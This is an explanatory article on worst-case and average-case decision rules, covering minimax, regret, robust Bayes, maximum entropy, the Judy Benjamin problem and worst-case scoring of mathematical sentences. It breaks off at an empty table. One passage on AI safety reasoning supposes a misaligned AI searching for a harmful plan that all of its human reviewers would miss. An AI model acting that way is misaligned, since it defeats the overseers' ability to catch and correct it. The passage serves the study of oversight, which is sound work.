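# Worst-case and average-case beliefs for advanced AI agents

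## Two ways to prepare for an unknown world

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, should choose when the result depends on facts it does not know. An agent taking the average-case stance assigns a probability to each way the world might be and chooses the option with the best probability-weighted average outcome. An agent taking the worst-case stance lists the possibilities it cannot rule out and chooses the option whose worst outcome among them is least bad. Computer scientists adopt the worst-case stance when they state how long an algorithm can take on the hardest possible input, and cryptographers adopt it when they assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. Some AI safety researchers favour building it into AI agents, so that a system acting with little supervision guards against outcomes it considers unlikely.

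### One table, four rules

A merchant has to get a cargo across a strait, and the weather will be either calm or stormy. Act A is to ship the cargo uninsured, which costs nothing in calm weather and 10 in a storm. Act B is to send it round by land, which costs 4 in either weather. Act C is to ship it with partial insurance. The premium is 1 and the insurer covers 4 of the 10 lost in a storm, so the merchant pays 1 in calm weather and 7 in a storm.

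| Act | Loss if calm | Loss if storm | Expected loss, storm probability 0.1 | Expected loss, storm probability 0.3 | Regret if calm | Regret if storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1 | 3 |

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it sees further evidence. The expected loss of an act is the average of its losses, weighted by those probabilities. If the probability of a storm is p, the expected loss is 10p for A, 4 for B and 1 + 6p for C. A merchant who puts p at 0.1 and minimizes expected loss picks A, and would do so for any p below a quarter. The merchant would pick C for p between a quarter and a half, and B for p above a half. So the prior need not be exact, but it must fall on the right side of a quarter.

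The minimax rule does not use p. It picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. The largest losses are 10, 4 and 7, so the merchant picks B. (When the table lists rewards instead of losses, the rule is called maximin.) This protection is expensive if storms are rare. At p = 0.1, the land route costs 4 on every trip, while shipping uninsured would cost 1 on average.

Most merchants know something between these extremes. Suppose the harbour records show only that storms occur on 10 to 30 percent of days. An agent's credal set, written Γ, is the set of distributions it has not ruled out, and here Γ contains every p from 0.1 to 0.3. The Γ-minimax rule, also called robust Bayes, minimizes the largest expected loss over Γ. All three acts have their largest expected loss at p = 0.3 (B's is the same for every p), so the rule selects C, which has the lowest expected loss there, at 2.8.

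*Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage for Signals with Low SNR* (Vimalajeewa, DasGupta and colleagues, 2023) points out that this rule reduces to ordinary averaging when Γ holds a single prior and to minimax when Γ holds all of them. For the merchant, the rule selects A if the upper end of the range is below a quarter, C if it is between a quarter and a half, and B if it is above a half. The lower end makes no difference in this table, because no act gets cheaper in a storm. The guarantee depends on the range being accurate. If the records mislead and storms come on 60 percent of days, C costs 4.6 on average, well over the guaranteed 2.8, and the land route would have been better.

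Under the last rule, the agent tries to keep regret small instead of loss. Regret is the loss suffered minus the loss of the best available act, judged in hindsight. The best act loses nothing in calm weather, and in a storm the best act is B, which loses 4. Subtracting these amounts from each act's losses gives the two right-hand columns of the table. The largest regrets are 6 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so a merchant who minimises the largest regret, and who must settle on one act, picks C without any information about the weather. Switching from loss to regret doesn't change an averaging merchant's choice, because it subtracts the same amount, 4p, from the expected loss of every act.

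### Nature as an opponent, and the use of dice

The standard way to picture worst-case rules is to imagine an opponent called Nature who picks the state of the world or its probabilities. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, describe a game in which the decision maker chooses an act and Nature simultaneously chooses a distribution from Γ. The decision maker's expected loss is Nature's gain.

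A saddle point of this game is a pair of one act and one distribution where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the merchant's problem, the pair is act C and p = 0.3. No act has a lower expected loss than C when p = 0.3, and no probability in the range gives C a higher expected loss than 0.3 does. Grünwald and Dawid prove that when a saddle point exists, its act is Γ-minimax and its distribution is the least favourable one in Γ, meaning the one against which the best response has the highest expected loss. The cautious merchant therefore makes the same choice here as an averaging merchant who believes that p is 0.3.

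This links the two stances closely. A saddle point always exists if there are finitely many outcomes and acts, losses are bounded, the credal set includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members, and the decision maker may randomise. If the loss is the logarithmic penalty used to score forecasts, the least favourable distribution is the one with the greatest entropy. Outside these conditions the correspondence can fail. For example, Vimalajeewa and colleagues note that no least favourable prior exists for estimating the mean of a normal distribution when the mean is unbounded. They also warn that the least favourable prior changes with the loss function in ways that are hard to intuit.

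The proviso about randomising matters for regret. Suppose the merchant rolls a die, ships with insurance (C) on one to four, and goes by land (B) on five or six. The expected regret is then 2 in calm weather (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) and 2 in a storm (2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0), whereas the worst-case regret is 3 for C alone and 4 for B alone.

The die helps against an opponent because C is vulnerable to storms and B to calm weather. An opponent who knows which one the merchant will choose can send the weather that does more damage. If the opponent knows the plan but not the roll, both kinds of weather do the same damage on average. When the distribution of weather is known, rolling a die can't improve on the best single option, because the expected loss of a mixture is an average of the expected losses of its parts. At p = 0.5, for instance, B and C each have an expected regret of 2, and so does any mixture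 of the two.

Grünwald and Dawid show the same effect in a smaller problem. An agent must guess a bit, 0 or 1, and loses 1 if it is wrong. Any fixed guess has a worst-case loss of 1, while guessing by tossing a fair coin lowers the worst-case expected loss to one half. The least favourable distribution puts equal probability on the two bits, and every way of guessing has the same expected loss under it. So the agent can't tell from that distribution alone that it should toss the coin, and has to look at the whole game.

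The merchant's expected regret of 2 is an average over the die roll, so the regret on a particular day may still be 3 or 4. The roll must also stay hidden until Nature has moved, because a saboteur who saw it first could raise the expected regret to 10/3, which is worse than choosing C outright. If the merchant cares about loss instead of regret, the die doesn't help, because a storm causes a loss of at least 4 whatever the merchant does, and B already limits the loss to 4.

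### Where the rules came from

John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem for games in 1928. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald applied the idea to statistics, treating the choice of a statistical procedure as a move in a two-person game against Nature. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) extended the theory of such games and used it to prove that minimax solutions exist under weak conditions. Wald argued that a statistician who does not know how Nature chooses may reasonably act as if Nature wished the statistician harm, though he did not believe that it does. He used priors as mathematical tools without assuming that a true prior existed, and he showed that under fairly general conditions a minimax procedure is also the best procedure for some prior.

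Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's work in 1951, objected to applying minimax to plain losses and proposed measuring each act against the best the agent could have done in the same state, a difference now called regret. The merchant's table illustrates his objection. A merchant who buys a perfect weather forecast for 0.01 units can ship uninsured in calm weather and go by land in a storm, and will never lose more than 4.01. Under minimax on losses, the merchant rejects the forecast, because B without it never loses more than 4. Under minimax on regret, the merchant buys it, because the worst regret falls from 2 to 0.01. Savage also defended the regret version for committees and scientific communities, whose members hold different probabilities. It limits the largest sacrifice that any member has to make, as judged by that member's own probabilities. He later lost faith in minimax as a foundation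 for statistics, and by 1961 was calling it an acknowledged failure.

The rule for partly known priors dates from the same years. Vimalajeewa and colleagues credit it to Herbert Robbins, who published it in 1951. I. J. Good took up related questions in a 1952 paper on rational decisions. The motive was practical, since people can seldom state a prior exactly but can often describe a family of priors that fits what they know (Vidakovic 2000, *Γ-Minimax*).

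### Three places for a worst-case assumption

Calling an agent "pessimistic" may mean that it believes bad outcomes are likely, like the merchant who is convinced that p is 0.3 and chooses by the average outcome. It may also mean that the agent uses a cautious decision rule without holding that belief, like the merchant who allows any p from 0.1 to 0.3 and applies Γ-minimax. Both merchants pick C, so we can't tell from their choice of cargo which kind of pessimism each one has.

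A bet distinguishes the two merchants. Suppose neither has cargo at sea, and someone offers each a ticket for 0.2 that pays 1 in a storm. The merchant who believes the probability of a storm is 0.3 expects to gain 0.1 and buys. The Γ-minimax merchant declines because the ticket loses 0.1 on average if p = 0.1. This merchant also declines a ticket for 0.8 that pays 1 in calm weather, because p might be 0.3. An agent with a pessimistic belief will bet on disaster at the right price, whereas a cautious rule leads an agent to decline to bet. Statisticians mostly have the rule in mind. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Least-favourable distribution*, practical work seldom uses that distribution and instead seeks a decision that limits the greatest loss.

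An agent's designers can also assume the worst, whatever the agent itself believes or does. Engineers may test a routing program against every possible sequence of storms even though the program itself only computes averages. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued that researchers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend) assume the worst for several distinct reasons and tend to conflate them.

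The strongest reason to plan for the worst case is that something is searching for the flaw. If ten people review the plans of a misaligned AI, the AI will look for a harmful plan that all ten miss, so the rarity of such plans is not reassuring. Blocking some of the ways past the reviewers accomplishes little while others stay open. By contrast, the training process that produced the AI adjusts a model to score well and does not search for dangerous models, so the risk depends on how common those are among the models it might find. If half of them were safe, the developers would have roughly an even chance of getting a safe one. A single project can therefore call for worst-case reasoning about the review and ordinary probability about the training. Shlegeris admitted to having confused the two.

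His other reasons apply even if the worst case is unlikely. Cryptographers assume total eavesdropping because a method that is secure against it is also secure against anything milder. A researcher may work on bleak scenarios because effort matters most there. In a simple model where the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, extra work helps most when the odds of catastrophe are about even, so someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should plan for worlds worse than expected, and someone who thinks it likely should plan for better ones. A hundred separate failures may also deserve attention together even if none would alone.

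Mary Phuong, commenting on a draft, reduced the list to two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to direct effort at the worlds where they do. The distinction matters when someone calls a scenario far-fetched. A cryptographer can agree and still prepare for it. Someone who fears an intelligent adversary has to argue that the adversary will seek out exactly the far-fetched case, and also has to defend the claim that the adversary exists.

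None of this settles whether an agent should assume the worst case or the average case when it faces a new kind of problem. In 2017 Abram Demski, then a new researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, urged his colleagues to use adversarial assumptions more often, because they provide guarantees that averages do not. One reader doubted that this would help, since describing the right class of adversaries may be as hard as describing the right prior. The merchant faces the same difficulty, because someone who cannot justify 0.1 as the probability of a storm will still have to justify 0.3 as its upper limit.

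Demski also noticed that the case for averaging partly assumes an adversary. A well-known argument for using probabilities is that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets, called a "Dutch book", that loses money however the world turns out. Another reader replied that the parallel argument for consistent preferences needs no adversary. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then whenever it pays to act on those preferences, it pays for something it could have had for free. Demski found the mixture of average-case and worst-case reasoning puzzling, and left open how to choose between them for a given problem.

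## Predicting a loaded die from its average

The merchant's credal set was a range for a single probability. A forecaster who must give probabilities for the six faces of a loaded die, knowing only its average roll, has a far larger set to guard against. In this problem, the best known of its kind, the cautious forecast still has an exact form. It matches the forecast given by the maximum-entropy rule, which physicists adopted for other reasons.

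The physicist Edwin Jaynes posed this problem in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962. As Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* restates it, someone has tossed a die many times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5, while a fair die would average about 3.5. What probability should we give each face on the next toss?

Suppose for now that 4.5 is the die's true long-run average. The credal set Γ then contains every die with that average. One of them shows only 4 and 5, equally often. Another shows 6 on 70 percent of tosses and 1 on the rest. The fair die is outside Γ.

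### Jaynes's forecast

Jaynes's rule is to choose the distribution in Γ with the greatest entropy. The entropy of a die is the expected log loss of a forecaster who knows its probabilities, so it measures how unpredictable the rolls are even to that forecaster. Entropy is 0 bits for a die that always lands the same way and 2.58 bits for a fair one. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, called estimates obtained this way "maximally noncommittal" about everything except the given information. He wanted a rule that would lead two people with the same information to assign the same probabilities.

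A small adjustment shows the form of the chosen distribution. Moving a small probability 2ε from a face x between 2 and 5 to its neighbours, with ε going to each of x − 1 and x + 1, keeps the total at 1 and the average at 4.5, so the altered die is still in Γ. To first order, the entropy changes by ε[2 log p(x) − log p(x − 1) − log p(x + 1)]. This change must be zero at the maximum, because otherwise a shift in one direction or the other would raise the entropy. Hence p(x)² = p(x − 1) × p(x + 1), so the six probabilities form a geometric sequence, p(x) = c × rˣ. The same exponential form appears in statistical mechanics.

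If r is 1, the die is fair, and as r grows, the average rises towards 6. The average is 4.5 when r is about 1.449, which makes c about 0.0375.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Log loss if it comes up (bits) | 4.20 | 3.67 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 2.06 | 1.52 |

This distribution's entropy of 2.33 bits doesn't make it a good estimate of the die. Within Γ, the probability of a six can be anything from 0 to 0.7, and nothing in the evidence favours 0.347. Jaynes himself wrote that the rule reliably predicts only quantities for which the resulting distribution is sharply peaked, as it is for the enormous numbers of particles in a gas. The distribution for one die is not sharply peaked.

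### Why the same forecast is the safest

The forecast is also justified, even if it describes the die poorly, because it has the smallest worst-case expected log loss over Γ of all possible forecasts. Grünwald and Dawid's proof for constraints on averages is short enough to give in full. Let L(P, q) be the expected log loss of a forecaster who announces q when the die is P, H(P) the entropy of P, and m the maximum-entropy forecast.

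Because m(x) is c × rˣ, its log loss on face x is a straight line, about 4.74 − 0.535x. Each extra spot lowers the penalty by the same amount. The expected penalty therefore depends on the die only through its average number of spots, and for every die in Γ it is

L(P, m) = 4.74 − 0.535 × 4.5 = 2.33 bits.

Decision theorists call a choice with this property an equalizer because its expected loss is the same for every member of Γ. Since m is itself in Γ, its entropy H(m) is also 2.33 bits.

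The proof also needs the fact that no forecast for a die P has a lower expected log loss than P itself (the information inequality). For any positive t, the natural logarithm of t is at most t − 1. Setting t = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over the rolls of P shows that the average of log(q/p) is at most zero. So L(P, q) is at least L(P, P), which is H(P), with equality only if q is P.

For any die P in Γ, the entropy H(P) is at most L(P, m) by the information inequality, and L(P, m) equals H(m) by the equalizer property. So no die in Γ has more entropy than m, which confirms that the adjustment argument found a true maximum. If the die is m, any other forecast q has loss L(m, q), which is more than H(m). The worst-case loss for q is therefore above 2.33 bits, while the worst-case loss for m is exactly 2.33 bits, so m is the unique Γ-minimax forecast.

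The argument also settles who has the advantage in the game. Suppose Nature has to reveal the die before the forecaster speaks. The forecaster announces that die and pays its entropy, so the most that Nature can extract is the largest entropy in Γ. If the forecaster has to speak first, Nature picks the worst die for that forecast. In symbols,

sup over P of inf over q of L(P, q) = inf over q of sup over P of L(P, q).

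("Sup" and "inf" are the largest and smallest values, or the limits that the values approach if there is no largest or smallest.) Both sides equal 2.33 bits, so neither player is worse off for going first. The forecaster could have announced any distribution, including one outside Γ. Grünwald and Dawid point out that their proof shows the best choice is in Γ without requiring it to be.

They trace the idea back at least to Topsøe (1979), *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, which describes it as a game about codes. An observer has to transmit the results of many rolls in binary digits and first chooses a string for each face, with shorter strings for the faces that should be common. A string of k digits corresponds to a probability of 2 to the power −k, so the losses in the table are the ideal string lengths. (Real codes approach the fractional lengths by encoding many rolls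 together.) Nature then chooses the die. With lengths taken from m, the observer needs 2.33 digits a roll on average, whichever die in Γ nature chooses. Topsøe also shows that if the observer uses lengths suited to another distribution q, the worst-case average is at least 2.33 plus the extra digits a roll that those lengths require when the die is m.

Few people noticed the result. Topsøe (2014), in *A Quantitative Theory of Cognition with Applications*, reports that a researcher named Pfaffelhuber had found the game-theoretic view independently. Topsøe learned of this only about twenty years after his own paper. He had hoped to present the argument to Jaynes at a conference in Paris in 1993, but Jaynes was too ill to attend.

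### What caution costs

The guarantee of 2.33 bits has a drawback whose size depends on the die. The table compares four forecasters on four dice. The first knows the die's probabilities, the second announces m, and the third gives every face a probability of one sixth. The fourth takes the average-case stance and considers two possibilities equally likely, the die showing only 4 and 5 and the maximum-entropy die. Under log loss, an averaging forecaster minimizes its expected loss by announcing the average of the distributions it considers, weighted by its prior.

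| Expected loss per roll (bits) | Only 4 and 5, equally often | 1 on 30%, 6 on 70% | Maximum-entropy die | Fair die (outside Γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the die | 1.00 | 0.88 | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| Announces m | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.86 |
| Gives each face 1/6 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Averages over two dice | 1.51 | 3.33 | 2.61 | 3.26 |

If the die shows only 4 and 5, the cautious forecaster loses 2.33 bits a roll, while a forecaster who knew the die's probabilities would lose 1. The averaging forecaster loses 1.51, because its prior gave weight to that die. Under its own prior it expects to lose 2.06 bits a roll, 0.27 less than the cautious forecaster, but that advantage depends on the prior. If the die shows only 1 and 6, the averaging forecaster loses 3.33 bits a roll, more than if it had known nothing and given each face a probability of one sixth. A forecaster who was certain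 of the 4-and-5 die, and gave the other faces no probability, would suffer an infinite loss the first time one of them came up.

The worst-case stance makes sense here if the forecaster has no idea how the die is loaded. If the die comes from a factory known for dice that favour the middle faces, m leaves out the most useful thing the forecaster knows, unless that fact is also built into Γ. A forecaster who cares more about how far their loss exceeds an informed rival's than about their total loss would minimise the worst-case regret instead, and would in general announce a different distribution.

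The last column shows what happens if the assumed average is wrong. Against a fair die, a forecaster who announces m has an expected penalty of 2.86 bits, which is about half a bit above the supposed maximum of 2.33 and also more than the 2.58 bits from announcing equal probabilities. Because the penalty falls as the spots rise, the guarantee still holds for any die that averages more than 4.5, where the expected penalty is below 2.33 bits. It fails only when the true average is below 4.5, and even then m does better than equal probabilities as long as the average is above about 4.02.

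A forecaster who suspects an error can widen Γ, for example to include every die with an average of at least 4. The safest forecast is then the maximum-entropy distribution for an average of exactly 4, which guarantees an expected loss of at most 2.52 bits. If the average is 4.5, the expected loss is 2.40 bits, only 0.07 more than with m. If the die is fair, it is 2.65 bits, which is less than the 2.86 with m but still above the guarantee.

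The easiest way to get Γ wrong is to mistake an observed average for the die's true average. In ten tosses, a fair die averages 4.5 or more about one time in twenty-five. Yet Jaynes's rule, applied in the usual way to a reported average of 4.5, gives the same forecast after ten tosses as after ten thousand. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, finds Jaynes's argument for equating the two averages unsatisfactory and points out that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities. A range for the true average that narrows with more tosses would at least take the number of tosses into account, though someone would still have to decide how wide to make it.

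### A different penalty, a different forecast

All of this assumed log loss, the natural penalty for someone who designs codes, or who repeatedly reinvests winnings in bets and cares about the growth rate of capital. Log loss may be wrong for other purposes, so Grünwald and Dawid define a generalised entropy for any loss. The generalised entropy of a distribution P is the expected loss of someone who knows P and chooses the best available act. For log loss it is the ordinary entropy, and for squared error in estimating a quantity it is the variance.

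The Brier score penalises a forecast by the sum of its squared errors: for each face, take the difference between the announced probability and what happened (1 for the face that came up, 0 for the others), square it, and add up the six results. Its generalised entropy is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Under zero-one loss the agent names a single face and loses 1 if it is wrong, so the generalised entropy is 1 minus the largest probability. In both cases the cautious act is still a best response to the member of Γ with the greatest generalised entropy, but that member is no longer m. Grünwald and Dawid work through a quantity with three possible values. Applying their method to the die gives these safe choices:

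| Penalty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss: probability announced | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Brier score: probability announced | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 |
| Zero-one loss: chance of naming the face | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Under the Brier score, the safe probabilities lie on a straight line instead of a curve, because a straight line makes the expected score depend only on the die's average. The line gives face 1 less than half the probability that m gives it. If the known average were above about 4.67, the line would fall below zero at face 1, and the safe Brier forecast would give that face zero probability. The safe forecast under log loss never does this while a 1 remains possible, because the penalty for rolling a 1 would be infinite.

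A forecast made for one scoring rule can do badly under another. If a forecaster announces the Brier probabilities but is scored by log loss, the worst-case expected loss is 2.80 bits, which occurs when the die shows only 1 and 6. Equal probabilities would have a lower worst case. Under the Brier score, m, the forecast made for log loss, can have an expected score of 0.823, barely better than the 0.833 of equal probabilities. The Brier forecast limits the expected score to 0.776.

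The danger is clearest under zero-one loss. An agent who treats m as its beliefs and must name one face will name 6 every time, so it is always wrong against the die that shows only 4 and 5. The least favourable die for this game gives probability 1/4 to each of 3, 4, 5 and 6. Those four faces are equally good guesses against it, so, as with the guessed bit, it doesn't determine how the agent should divide its guesses. Naming 3, 4, 5 and 6 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 guarantees at least a 1/4 chance of being right on any die in Γ, because the chance of being right when face x comes up is at least (x − 2)/10, which averages to at least 1/4. Naming 4, 5 and 6 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 gives the same guarantee.

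A Γ-minimax agent therefore can't compute one cautious distribution and use it for every decision, because which forecast is safe depends on the penalty. An averaging agent can settle its probabilities before it knows the penalty and reuse them each time.

As in the merchant's game, Γ should include every mixture of its members (be convex) and its boundary (be closed). Suppose that Γ consists only of six dice, each of which always shows a different face. Each die has zero entropy, but a forecaster who doesn't know which one is in play can't guarantee a loss below 2.58 bits, so the two sides of the sup and inf equation are 0 and 2.58. Adding the mixtures restores equality without raising the forecaster's worst-case loss, because a die that Nature picks at random behaves like a mixed die on a single roll.

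Whether Γ includes its boundary matters less. If Γ held only the dice averaging strictly more than 4.5, their entropies would come arbitrarily close to 2.33 bits without reaching it, so Nature would have no best move, but the forecaster would still have one. Topsøe proved that for a convex set with bounded entropy, the forecaster has a unique best code, even if the distribution it matches lies just outside the set.

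### The clash with Bayesian updating

Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should maximise entropy. They note that minimax rules have their own problems and concede that maximum entropy still conflicts with Bayesian updating in their wider theory. They quote a referee who said that, instead of resolving the conflict, they "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality".

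The conflict begins with an agent who assigns each face a probability of one sixth. If the agent learns that the roll was odd, it deletes the even faces and rescales the rest, which is ordinary conditioning. But as Yu (2025) explains in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, news that the die's average is 4.5 doesn't pick out any of the six faces, so a Bayesian first has to enlarge the list of possibilities until the news corresponds to some of them.

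However a Bayesian agent updates on news, its present probability for a face must equal the average of the probabilities it might have afterward, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony proved that maximum entropy can obey this law only if the agent already assigns probability one to the die's average turning out to be 3.5.

Comparing two pairs of faces shows why. Under m, faces 1 and 6 together have a probability of 0.40, and faces 3 and 4 have 0.28. The outer pair is more probable for every reported average except 3.5, because the outer terms of a geometric sequence add up to more than the inner ones unless all the terms are equal. Before the report, the agent gives each pair a probability of one third. These equal probabilities can't be the average of later probabilities that favor the outer pair, unless the agent gave probability zero to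 hearing any average other than 3.5.

A bookmaker who knows that a report of the average is coming could exploit an agent that trades at these probabilities. The bookmaker buys from the agent a ticket that pays 1 on faces 1 or 6, and sells the agent a ticket that pays 1 on faces 3 or 4, each at a price of 1/3. If the reported average is 4.5, the bookmaker reverses both trades and makes a profit of 0.12. The bookmaker also profits from any other reported average except 3.5.

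Brian Skyrms replied in 1985 with a construction in which the two methods agree. He starts with every possible sequence of N rolls, treats them all as equally likely, and removes those whose average is not close to the reported one. When N is large, nearly all the remaining sequences contain the six faces in the maximum-entropy proportions, because far more sequences have those proportions than any others with the same average. Yu works through the example for a reported average of 5 and gets exactly the distribution given by Jaynes's rule.

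Teddy Seidenfeld objected that this works only in a degenerate model. Before the deletion, almost every long sequence averages about 3.5, which is the same certainty that Friedman and Shimony had found. Arthur Hobson had earlier argued that such certainty is harmless because a prediction with probability one is only the best available from the data and may still be false. Yu goes further and argues that every enlarged list implies some prior opinion about future news. If that is an objection to Skyrms, it also applies to all the alternatives, and Bayesians would have to admit that they can't handle this kind of news.

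Yu is right that some prior opinion is unavoidable, but some opinions are easier to defend than others. An agent could spread its prior over all possible loaded dice, expect averages anywhere between 1 and 6, and treat a report of 4.5 as ordinary evidence of loading. In Skyrms's list, the rolls are those of a fair die, so a long-run average of 4.5 is a very unlikely run of luck. Skyrms's construction gives the right probabilities for a roll picked at random from the recorded ones, but not for the next roll, which was Jaynes's question. An agent that treats every sequence as equally likely should still assign one sixth to each face on the next roll, because under that assumption past rolls carry no information about future ones.

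Under the minimax reading, the forecaster can avoid the bookmaker more easily. A forecaster who announces m to limit its log loss need not believe it, and so can decline the tickets, as the Γ-minimax merchant can. But the numbers in m are then no longer beliefs that the forecaster can use in other decisions or update by Bayes' rule when a roll comes in.

### Judy Benjamin

In 1981 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the conflict with a story about a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin. Her map divides the region into Red and Blue territory, and each territory into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. She thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. Then headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area.

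Maximum entropy raises Judy's probability of being in Blue territory from 0.5 to 0.533. Among the distributions with 3-to-1 odds inside Red, the one with the greatest entropy puts 0.266 on each Blue quadrant, 0.351 on Red headquarters and 0.117 on Red Second Company. Most people feel that the message is only about Red territory and gives her no information about whether she is in it. On that view, each Blue quadrant stays at 1/4, and the Red half divides into 3/8 and 1/8.

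Her probability of being in Blue would also have risen if the odds had been 1 to 3, or anything else except even. So before the message arrived, she could have known that it would probably make her more confident of being in Blue and could not make her less confident. Friedman and Shimony found the same fault in the rule's treatment of the die. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, cite this case as one where the rule misleads, although several authors have derived the rule from axioms as the only reasonable way to update.

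Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, reply that Judy needs no special rule. She can condition on the message and get the intuitive answer if she uses a richer set of possibilities, in which the message is an event. One such set contains every way of assigning probabilities to the four quadrants. The message rules out the assignments with the wrong odds inside Red. Judy's probability for Blue stays at one half if her prior treats Red's total probability as independent of how that probability is divided within Red.

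However, conditioning can also support the other side. Yu reports that Anubav Vasudevan (2020) used a construction like Skyrms's to justify the maximum-entropy answer. Two enlargements of the same story lead to different answers, so we can't choose one just because it agrees with Bayes' rule. The choice has to depend on which enlargement describes how headquarters came to send the message.

The maximum-entropy answer looks less strange as the solution to a minimax problem. Suppose Judy is scored by log loss on her true location. With the intuitive probabilities, her loss is 2 bits if she is in Blue and an expected 1.81 bits if she is in Red, so an opponent who could choose her territory would put her in Blue. Shifting some probability to Blue equalizes the two losses at 1.91 bits. But the opponent can choose the territory only because Γ contains every distribution that fits the message, including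 those that put her in Blue for certain. Γ doesn't require the even odds between Red and Blue that Judy started with.

If she trusts those even odds, she can add them to Γ as a second constraint, and the safest forecast is then exactly the intuitive one. But if she assigned them only because she had no idea where she was, it is fair to model her as facing an opponent who may put her anywhere, and she can use 0.533 as a hedge without having to believe it.

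## Assigning probabilities to undecided mathematical sentences

The die forecaster and Judy Benjamin were uncertain about physical facts, but an agent can also be uncertain about mathematics, even when it knows all the axioms. The standard axioms of set theory, for example, neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. An undecided sentence like this is true in some models of the theory and false in others, where a model is a mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold. What probability should an agent give such a sentence?

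The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed an answer in *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*. The agent chooses the probabilities that would score best if an adversary then picked the least favourable model.

### The worst-case score

Each sentence φ has a positive weight μ(φ), and the weights add up to 1. Garrabrant suggests halving the weight for every extra bit needed to write the sentence. The agent gives each sentence a number P(φ) between 0 and 1, and these numbers need not obey the laws of probability. Its score in a model M is

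Bayes(M, P) = Σ μ(φ) log₂ P(φ) over the sentences true in M + Σ μ(φ) log₂(1 − P(φ)) over the sentences false in M.

This is the weighted sum of log loss over all sentences, with the sign reversed. A perfect score is 0, and an agent that gives every sentence probability 1/2 scores −1 in every model. The worst-case score of P is its lowest score over all models (or the infimum, if there is no lowest). In the die example, the minimax forecast for log loss was the maximum-entropy distribution. Here there are infinitely many sentences, and Garrabrant first had to prove that a best assignment exists.

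He takes a sequence of assignments whose worst-case scores approach the highest possible value, and extracts a subsequence whose probabilities converge for every sentence. If the limit scored below that value in some model, finitely many sentences would be enough to show it, and later assignments in the subsequence would also score too low in that model. So the limit's worst-case score equals the highest possible value.

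Only one assignment can achieve the best worst-case score. Suppose two did, and one gave a sentence probability 0.5 while the other gave it 0.9. Garrabrant blends them by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Odds of 1 and 9 become 3, which is a probability of 0.75. If the sentence is true, the blend loses 0.415 bits, while the original two lose 0.576 on average. If it is false, the blend loses 2 bits and the originals lose 2.161 on average. The gain is 0.161 bits either way, so the blend would have a better worst case than the original two, which contradicts the assumption that theirs was the best.

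The best assignment is also coherent, meaning that its numbers are the probabilities given by some distribution over models. Suppose an agent gives 1/2 to each of the sentences "A", "A and B" and "A and not B". This is incoherent because the last two probabilities should add up to the first. Counting the three sentences equally, the agent loses 3 bits in every model, but it would lose only 2.755 if it changed the probabilities to 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The gain is the same in every model because exactly one of the two conjunctions is true when A is true, and neither is when A is false. Garrabrant shows that a similar correction is available whenever probabilities fail to add up in this way, so an incoherent assignment can't have the best worst case.

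This gives Garrabrant a test for incoherence. An assignment is incoherent exactly when some other assignment beats it in every model by at least a fixed amount, and the largest such amount measures how incoherent it is. For the agent above, it is 0.245 bits. No assignment can beat a coherent one this way, because if the model is drawn from the agent's own distribution, announcing different probabilities can't improve the agent's expected score. Garrabrant thought the measure might be useful because in practice an agent usually can't compute a coherent assignment and has to approach one through incoherent ones.

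### Two unrelated sentences

Coherence doesn't make the probabilities sensible. Suppose A and B are undecided and logically unrelated, so the adversary can make each of them true or false regardless of the other. Suppose also that the score counts only "A", "B" and "A and B", with equal weights. An agent that assigns 1/2 to all three loses 3 bits in every model. No assignment has a better worst case, because the adversary can toss a fair coin to make A and B both true or both false. Each of the three sentences is then true with probability 1/2, so any forecaster loses an average of at least 1 bit on each.

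These probabilities are coherent, but the only distribution over the four cases that fits them gives probability 1/2 to A and B both being true and 1/2 to both being false. The cautious agent therefore treats two unrelated sentences as if they must have the same truth value.

If the score also counts "A and not B", "B and not A" and "neither A nor B", with the same weights, the safest assignment gives each of the four conjunctions probability 1/4. The agent then loses 5.25 bits in every model, compared with 6 bits if it gave every sentence probability 1/2. The middle row of the table shows the result when the three added sentences have a tenth of the weight of the others.

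| Sentences that count | P(A) and P(B) | P(A and B) | Chance that A and B agree | P(B) after conditioning on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
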